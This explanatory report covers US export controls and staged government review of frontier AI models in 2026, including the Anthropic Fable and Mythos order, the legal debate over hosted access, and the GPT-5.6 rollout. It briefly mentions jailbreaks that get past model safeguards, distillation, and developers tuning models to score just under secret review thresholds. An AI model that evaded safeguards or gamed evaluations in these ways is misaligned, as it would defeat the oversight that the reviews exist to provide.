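# Export controls and access restrictions on frontier AI models outside the United States, and whether staged approval can hold under competitive pressure

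## What is being restricted and how export control works

Export controls on frontier AI models are legal limits on which foreigners may obtain or use them, and on what terms. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and most come from a few companies in the United States and China. Suppose an American company has just finished a new one. Banks, hospitals and software firms in London, Toronto and Seoul want to use it as soon as it comes out. Officials in Washington have learned that it can find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and they want to decide who gets it and when.

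Officials first used export law for this purpose on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department then lifted the restriction in steps over 18 days. The wider question is whether officials can approve new models for one group of users at a time, with checks along the way, when the developer loses money by waiting and competitors abroad do not have to wait.

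### Chips, weights, access and outputs

"Controlling a model" can mean controlling any of four things, and they behave very differently once they have crossed a border.

The familiar export controls on AI apply to chips, the processors used to train and run models. US officials cannot recall a chip once it is in a foreign data centre, but they can impose legal obligations on whoever holds it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November 2026, may require a foreign data centre to get a licence long after its chips have arrived, if it starts to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters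 in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore affects Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet without importing them. Chip controls make it harder for a rival to build a model, but they don't stop foreigners from using American models.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Exporting weights means sending a copy of a file, which the recipient can duplicate without limit and the owner cannot get back. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some model weights on the control list, but the government never enforced the rule, announced its end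 in May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. The rule did not require licenses for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file once it has been published worldwide.

Hosted access is the use of a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The customer sends prompts and receives answers but never has the weights, so the provider can cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what this means for countries without frontier developers of their own, stresses that a cutoff can happen within days and without notice, to allies as much as to anyone else. Lawyers disagree about whether hosted access is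 an export.

A model's outputs, such as a paragraph, a working program or a list of weaknesses in somebody's network, cross the border as the user receives them, and the user keeps them. Closing the user's account later does not retrieve attack code the model has already written. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that some outputs are themselves controlled technology, since the EAR cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. In practice, developers restrict outputs with filters and by training the model to refuse. Users try to get round both with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

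Model outputs also weaken the claim that hosted access is fully reversible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. A customer who has done this for three months keeps part of the original model's ability after the provider cuts off access.

Because of these differences, staged release only suits models that stay on their developers' servers. A developer can give fifty organisations hosted access, watch what they do with it, and then widen access to five thousand or withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control access in stages. The value of staged release depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind hosted ones.

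### Items, destinations, users and uses

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and what for, according to a BIS guide for beginners that the ship insurer Steamship Mutual reproduces.

The November 2026 chip rule depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The item is an advanced AI chip. On destination, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which such a chip needs a licence, because it judged the risk of onward smuggling there too high. The requirement for those five countries also depends on the end user. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it does not apply when the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. BIS also keeps standing lists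 of problem users, the best known being the Entity List. The end use matters because a data centre that sells computing power to Chinese firms needs a licence, while one that only runs product recommendations for an online shop does not.

A licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies for it, and BIS may refuse it or grant it with conditions. A licence exception is standing permission for a whole class of transactions, with no application needed. For example, one exception lets a US citizen going hunting in Canada take a shotgun in their baggage.

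The June order was unusual compared with this scheme. It covered two named items for every destination, foreign person and use, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for that combination.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows a Brazilian colleague the drawings of a controlled machine has exported them to Brazil. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a physics laboratory at Stanford, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training as ways this can happen. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, do not count as foreign persons under the rule. According to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, fundamental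 research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish is also exempt. The rule first affects an AI developer's own staff, because many of the researchers who handle model weights hold foreign passports.

An "is informed" letter from BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named transaction, even if the item was not previously controlled. It requires no public rulemaking. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before its October rule on sales to China, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) recounts. Officials like the letters because they take effect immediately, but the government does not publish them, so other companies cannot tell what would prompt one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the letters often come before a broader public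 rule, which suggests treating them as a stopgap.

Foreign availability means that a comparable product exists from suppliers the control doesn't cover. If an army that is refused an American night-vision camera can buy as many equally good ones as it likes from a foreign maker, the American firm loses a sale and the army is no worse off. Under regulations that date from an older export statute, BIS formally assesses whether an item of comparable quality is actually available from a source outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. A country's own production counts as well, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, so a Chinese model can count as foreign availability for China. Quantity was often the hard criterion to meet for cameras or machine tools, but anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost no money,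 though running it still takes chips. The dispute is then almost entirely about whether the model's quality is comparable, and for which tasks.

### Staged approval and its neighbours

Under staged approval, a developer releases a model to one group of users after another, with official review or consent between steps. The groups are typically the government, then trusted partners (organisations allowed to use a model before its general release), then the public, then foreign users, though the last two may get access at the same time. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set out the American version. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) describes a formally voluntary window of up to 30 days in which a developer can let the government assess a new model before any partner sees it, with public release typically following the partner phase.

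Unlike staged approval, a ban has no next step toward access. In practice the difference can be small, because a licence requirement that doesn't state how to qualify works as a ban until an official decides otherwise.

Phased release by the company itself looks almost identical from outside. Developers had been doing it for years before officials took an interest, and researchers have studied how to do it well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews three of the main proposals: Irene Solaiman's gradient from fully closed to fully open, Toby Shevlane's "structured access" through interfaces that the developer can monitor and revoke, and a paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues that recommends gated access for the most capable systems. All three leave decisions about access to the developer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) does too, but it sets out more detailed options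 for early access, from an open trial for all security developers to access for a handful of firms serving the highest-priority sectors.

The two arrangements differ in who can refuse access. Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a programme that gave selected organisations early use of their strongest cybersecurity models, and chose the members themselves. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late June 2026 the government was asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies got access. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto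 Licensing System* (2026) disagrees, calling the scheme voluntary "in name only". A fair test is whether a developer could extend access to the next group of users over an official's objection without suffering for it. Few developers would have counted on that after June 2026, so "staged approval" seems the right name for the American arrangement, whatever its legal form.

Finally, a fixed list of permitted countries determines access by a customer's location, not by time. The AI Diffusion Rule placed countries in tiers, and waiting did not improve a customer's access. These approaches can be combined. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a system in which different countries get different versions of the same hosted model, with the best version reserved for the closest partners.

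### What it means for a regime to hold

A staged approval regime holds only when developers keep to the stages, officials do not waive them under pressure, and excluded users do not get the restricted ability by another route. If those users can download a foreign model that does the same job, the stages fail to restrict their access even when developers and officials follow the rules.

Not every relaxation by officials is a waiver. If a developer fixes the weakness that worried the government and the government then opens the next stage, the regime has worked as intended. It is a waiver when the government opens the stage even though its original concern remains. Outsiders can only tell the two apart if they know the criteria, and in the American case they mostly do not. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had still not published its framework,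 and that even the set of models it covers was unclear. That same month, the administration dropped its request that developers keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Without a published standard, it is hard to say whether this was a sensible correction or a retreat.

Staged approval can work even if it only delays access to a model. If a stage is meant to give defenders two months to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool, the restriction on each model needs to last only two months. Export controls are usually expected to keep a technology from a rival for a decade, which is much harder.

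### The argument that such regimes are unstable

The case against staged approval rests on four premises.

A developer waiting for permission to sell a model still has to pay for its staff and computers. The best general statement of this problem is *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), in which law professors Doni Bloomfield of Fordham and Jeff Gordon of Vanderbilt treat an export control as a tax on the companies whose lead it is supposed to protect. They cite Federal Reserve research that chip controls took more than $150 billion off the market value of American firms. That figure is for long-lasting restrictions on chips, so it shows the direction of the effect on model developers but not its size. A 30-day review might cost them very little by comparison.

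A company's rivals gain while it waits for approval to release a model. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on release could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it with the promise of access without borders. Lawfare presents this as the market's response to the order, but Z.ai must have started building the model earlier, so the timing shows only that a competitor was ready to profit. American rivals also gain if officials hold back only one company, but not if all of them wait under the same rules.

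William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and push other countries to develop their own. The replacements may be worse, but buyers prefer them to nothing. His precedents include night-vision equipment, communications satellites, high-performance computers and encryption. A control fails only when a substitute has the restricted ability. If a rival takes an American firm's customers with a product that lacks that ability, the control costs the firm sales but still restricts access to the ability.

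Companies losing sales under export controls lobby for looser rules, pointing to foreign substitutes. The government relents, but may tighten the rules again after the next scare. Bloomfield and Gordon see this swing between strict and lax controls in the record on chips, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes "flip-flopping" in the handling of Anthropic's models.

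The last premise does not follow from the first three. For much of the Cold War, American companies lost sales to the Soviet bloc and could do almost nothing about it, and the controls stayed in place. Bloomfield and Gordon attribute this to federal spending. In 1960 the federal government supplied 65 per cent of the country's research and development money and was among the biggest buyers of advanced technology, so firms had little wish to quarrel with it. By 2024 its share of research and development funding was 19 per cent. They propose tax credits for the industries that controls hurt, to make companies more willing to tolerate the controls. If they are right, instability comes less from competition itself than from a government that asks companies to bear a cost and offers them nothing in return.

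## Whether using a model counts as an export

US export law clearly covers model weights that an American company sends abroad. It is much less certain that the law covers a developer in Toronto who types a question into a model running on a server in Oregon. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models depended on treating that use as an export too.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first American control on AI models covered only their weights. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that few if any released models had reached. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best of them, so the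 control would have narrowed each time someone published a better open-weight model.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, could receive controlled weights with few formalities. Companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Companies from other countries, including India and Brazil, needed a licence, and the rule also capped their countries' imports of advanced chips. Foreign customers in any tier could use hosted models without a licence. Mayer Brown notes that the rule covered weights but left open whether a model itself is legally "technology".

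The Commerce Department rejected the rule in May 2025, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security), but BIS did not remove the text from the regulations until 18 months later.

That delay complicates a point in a Harvard Law Review essay on the June order. The essay says Commerce probably could not have used the control list against Fable and Mythos, on the grounds that BIS had rescinded the entry for weights a year earlier. The entry still existed on paper, but to use it, officials would have had to revive a rule they had publicly denounced. Even then, they would have gained control only over the weights, which Anthropic was not offering to its customers.

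### The letter of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter instead. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, he required the company to get an individually validated licence before sending either model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

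He cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

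Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 lets BIS act immediately, but it covers a short list of countries, and Lutnick barred all foreign nationals. Section 4817(b)(1) is not tied to that list, but using it may require an interagency and public notice process. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House members from each party asked whether Commerce had followed that process, which they read § 4817(b)(2)(B) as requiring. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered at a July hearing, saying that the order had not gone through interagency review and that an "is informed" letter does not need it (S&P Global, 2026).

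Kessler's answer works for § 744.22 but much less well for § 4817. Commerce in effect relied on § 744.22 for speed and § 4817 for worldwide reach, and a court might not let it combine them. The government's best reply is probably that § 4817 allows "interim" controls, which would be of little use if they had to wait for the full procedure.

Commerce could defend the worldwide bar by citing the risk of diversion. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, describes officials' fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this fear some factual basis. Barring only Chinese and Russian accounts would have achieved little, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a Canadian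 address and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality.

This defence would justify a worldwide bar on almost anything a spy could buy through an intermediary, which would make the list of countries in § 744.22 pointless. It also doesn't explain why the line is drawn at nationality, because the same spy could use an American front.

A court would also want to know what the risk was. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that press reports gave two different triggers for the order: a jailbreak, and access to Mythos by a group with links to China. The report of the group's access rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company. Access by a China-linked group would fit § 744.22 rather well, but a jailbreak that any user might try fits it badly.

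Hoefer also separates two tests for whether a model is dangerous enough to control. An official can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence, that other public models could find the same software flaws, is relevant only to the first test. The House members asked Commerce whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The second test is easier for an agency to apply because it doesn't require a survey of other models, but nearly every frontier model would then qualify for control.

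### The argument that access is an export

Commerce can require an export licence only for an export, so it also has to show that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. The easiest case to make is that of an Anthropic researcher with a Brazilian passport who works on the weights in San Francisco. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, which would make this a deemed export. But Rozenshtein warns that a control on such researchers could shut out some of the people needed to fix the model, so enforcing the government's strongest legal claim would also do the most damage to its own aim.

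A Canadian in Toronto who uses a hosted model never receives its weights, and neither does a Brazilian student who uses it in Boston. To apply export controls to their use, the government has to argue that they receive something else that is controlled.

The export could be the model's answers. Rozenshtein raises the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model writes out the information needed to build or operate a controlled cyberattack tool, the user has certainly received that information.

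The argument is weak where it moves from some of a model's answers to the whole model. Most of what a model produces (contracts, translations, ordinary code) has nothing to do with a controlled item. Lutnick restricted the two models by name. He did not mention particular outputs and, as Mayer Brown observes, did not identify any controlled item that the models are needed for. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so it is very unlikely to refer to systems like Fable.

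To justify a ban on all access because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could. The theory could support a narrow control, such as one on giving foreign users working attack code, and the quality of the filters would then matter a great deal.

Commerce could also argue that, because of distillation, giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology a little at a time. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distilled its models, so it would be awkward for the company to play down the risk in court.

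This argument is weak because it treats distillation that a customer might attempt as something that has already happened. A developer in Toronto who asks forty questions a day isn't distilling the model. Even a customer who succeeds in distilling it gets new weights that imitate some of the original's behaviour, and never sees the original weights. Limiting how many questions each customer may ask would deal with much of the problem without checking anyone's nationality.

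### The argument that it is not

The opposing case depends mainly on the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule that Harvard Law Review discusses, BIS explained that a release has to reveal something about the technology. A foreign visitor's glance at a machine on a factory tour is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access" to technology. Someone using Fable sees none of its weights, architecture or source code. This is the strongest part of the case, and the government can only counter it by arguing that the model's answers themselves reveal the technology.

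BIS had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website after the June order. But they only interpret BIS's regulations, and BIS can change its interpretation. They also date from a time when hosted software could not write an attack program on request. BIS could reasonably decide that the opinions should not apply to AI models, though companies that relied on them would expect a public rule rather than a private letter to one company.

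Harvard Law Review adds an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from it. By the same reasoning, a chat session should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

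The analogy is reasonable, but it only helps users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an ordinary export. It also addresses only the argument from distillation and doesn't apply to model outputs that are dangerous in themselves.

The weakest argument on this side relies on the exception for published software in § 734.7 of the EAR. According to the Harvard Law Review, the exception gives Anthropic a plausible defense because the public had wide access to Fable. But this conflicts with the main argument against the order, which is that users never receive the model. If hosted access does not release a model to a customer, it is hard to see how it publishes the model to the public. A lawyer could plead the two arguments as alternatives but could not easily win on both. The exception would not have helped with Mythos, because Anthropic meant that model only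 for governments and selected business partners.

Under the law as it stood in June 2026, the argument that hosted access is not an export seems stronger. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote use of chips also supports this reading, because it applied the licence requirement to exports and transfers of the chips and did not declare that renting computing power is itself an export.

Another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, might have served the government better in one respect, because it covers many kinds of transactions as well as exports. The Treasury's sanctions office works under this act, and its sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the act bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers look much like information. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

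### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let Commerce regulate "remote access", a power Commerce later claimed, as well as exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

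The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. This would cover the developer in Toronto, and also the student in Boston if the server is in Oregon, because the definition depends on the user's nationality and distance from the machine, not on which side of the border they are on. It would no longer matter whether anything was "released". Commerce could act only if the Secretary determined that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill also extends the penalties for export violations to companies that provide unlawful access.

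The Secretary would still have to decide which models are risky enough, and the bill contains no test for that. Future disputes would be about the evidence of risk rather than the meaning of "export". The bill requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules and their economic effects, but explicitly does not require the committees' approval.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought Commerce lacked this power. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency may already have, and only one chamber has voted. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. A companion bill from Senator David McCormick has been in the same committee since December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access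 Security Act*. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge to the June order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The company had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside.

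Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the limits of the Export Control Reform Act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agency conduct. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion further argued that no entry on the control list covers access to a hosted model and that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

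In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". This mattered because the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone, so Legion had to show that its loss came from the order and not from a supplier's business decision.

The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act looked the most difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions taken under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual rules for judicial review. Legion would therefore have had to persuade a judge that Commerce had gone outside its statute altogether, which is harder to prove than a flawed procedure or weak reasoning.

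No judge ruled on these questions. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case once access had returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat of sudden disruption. Lutnick conceded nothing about the law in withdrawing the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and said a licence was no longer required, which implies that one had been required before.

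### Why nobody has tested the power

Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic is, however, suing the government in two courts over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A California judge appeared unconvinced by the security rationale, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*, but a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

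Anthropic had good reasons to treat the export order differently. Ignoring the letter to test it would have risked prosecution. If Anthropic had obeyed and sued, it might have stayed off the market during the case, and it would have been challenging officials whose consent it wanted for this release and probably the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also written that month that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) said this might hamper a lawsuit. It need not have, because Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions, and someone can want Congress to grant a power without agreeing that Commerce already has it.

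The government has its own reasons to avoid a ruling. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. That threat works as long as companies think it might be lawful or that challenging it in court would cost too much. A defeat in court would end it. Officials can keep the question open by settling early, as they did in June, which gives them a motive to keep restrictions short.

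Commerce could give the control a firmer legal basis without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests publishing an entry in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, with technical parameters identifying the models of concern. Every developer would then know whether it was affected. But the entry would settle only which models are controlled, and it would remain unclear whether hosted access to them counts as an export.

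So the control works as long as companies choose not to contest it. A developer that expects approval within a few weeks has little reason to sue. One that has waited six months while a rival sells a comparable model has much less to lose by suing, and it could win. Customers such as Legion, which took 11 days to file suit, are harder for officials to keep content, because there are many more customers than developers and most will never need anything from BIS.

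## The stages of US government review, from laboratory to foreign customer

Developers tolerate a review more readily if they know how long it will last and what will end it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits how long the government may have sole access to a new model. The later stages depend on a framework that the White House has shown to some companies but has not published.

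Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one subject to the review. If it is, the voluntary 30-day window applies, and the developer and the government choose the first partners together. In practice, sales to the public and to foreign customers come next, but the order has no rules for either.

### How 90 days became 30

The White House planned to issue an earlier version in May but abandoned the signing, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). That draft gave the government 90 days for review, and the news site Best AI Tools describes it as compulsory. Your AI Reference (2026), a similar site, cites the Council on Foreign Relations in attributing the cancellation to officials' fear that a long review would make the US less competitive with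 China. Best AI Tools reports that the investor David Sacks, a Trump adviser, and Elon Musk warned of a "chilling effect" on AI development. Musk had an interest in the outcome because his company xAI builds frontier models.

These accounts are second-hand, but they fit Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which reported that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the review should be.

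So competitive pressure seems to have weakened the review before it began. It is harder to say whether 30 days is too short, since both numbers look more like bargaining positions than estimates of how long testing takes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, that developers may decline to take part, and that officials may define covered models too narrowly.

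### Deciding which models are covered

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The director uses a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

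The framework may be broader. White House staff went through it with invited companies in early August. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but Axios found no clear definition of either phrase. Its sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would be left out.

There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA fears most. But secrecy also prevents an honest developer from working out on its own whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies whose models have significant cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask the government.

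In September, 28 advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay secret but ask for the standards and procedures to be made public. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The signatories include Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually campaigns for more, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of AI rules.

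If the NSA never answers a developer's question, nothing in the order stops the developer from releasing the model. The order also states that its review provisions do not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the June action against Anthropic as a stark contradiction of that promise. Legally, however, the promise limits only what officials can do under the review section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export law that Commerce relied on in June. A developer that releases a model without an answer therefore complies with the order but risks an export restriction afterwards.

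The framework does not cover open-weight models, and the text that officials showed to companies explicitly avoids restricting them after release. A developer could therefore escape review by publishing its weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The exemption probably matters little while the American companies with the strongest models keep them closed, but it would matter a great deal if one of them published its weights.

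### Up to 30 days with the government

Government testing before release began before the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The order added a time limit and a role for the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and it gave the government a say in who gets the model next.

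Any access has to come with protection against leaks, insiders and theft of intellectual property. According to Axios, the framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses each model, and it limits employees' access during the review. Axios did not specify whether this means the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting officials' access would protect the developer's secrets, but limiting its own staff's access would be a much greater burden, because the company could not freely use its best model in its work for a month.

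The government has its own reason for tight security. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems become an attractive target for hackers if they hold sensitive details of several unreleased models.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more useful, because developers often add filters and train a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its development. A jailbreak that works on an early version may fail on the finished one. But late submission also means the review happens when the developer is ready to start selling.

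The 30 days lead up to the date the developer plans to give the model to its partners. The order does not require officials to issue a decision or even a report by then. On paper, the model goes to the partners on that date even if an agency never opens it.

OpenAI wants to keep that default. According to longform.social, it has argued that a shortage of government staff should not delay a release, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, should not become a gatekeeper. This protects developers from a slow agency, but it could let a dangerous model be released because the testers were too busy to check it. That risk is real because the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which bodies would do the technical work and with what resources.

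Axios also reported that various administration officials will carry out the review, with no single office or agency in charge. This has some advantages, since the NSA knows more about hacking and CAISI knows more about testing AI models. But if four offices are involved, one could still object after the developer has satisfied the other three.

The government is a customer as well as a reviewer. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to finish testing it quickly, though it might also want the model before anyone else has it.

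### Release to trusted partners

A hospital or a bank could use the partner stage to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the model. The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches.

This would suggest ending the stage once defenders have repaired the worst flaws that the model can find. The order does not adopt that test or any other. It also does not set a minimum or maximum length for partners' early access, or define who can be a partner.

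The Center for American Progress points out that, without public criteria, an administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and there is no sign that this has happened. A published list of the kinds of organisation eligible for early access would make such favouritism easier to spot without requiring the NSA to reveal anything about its tests.

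Formally, a reviewer can't delay a model's release at this stage by not responding either, because the developer is still free to release it, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 was different.

### GPT-5.6 as a worked case

OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6 for about a month before its launch and expected it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected officials to approve each customer.

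The request came from the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the release with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick warned Altman against releasing it publicly without approval.

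| Date in 2026 | Who could use GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| From about late May | Government officials, in previews |
| 26 June | About 20 companies |
| 7 July | A wider preview group, including customers abroad |
| 9 July | The general public |

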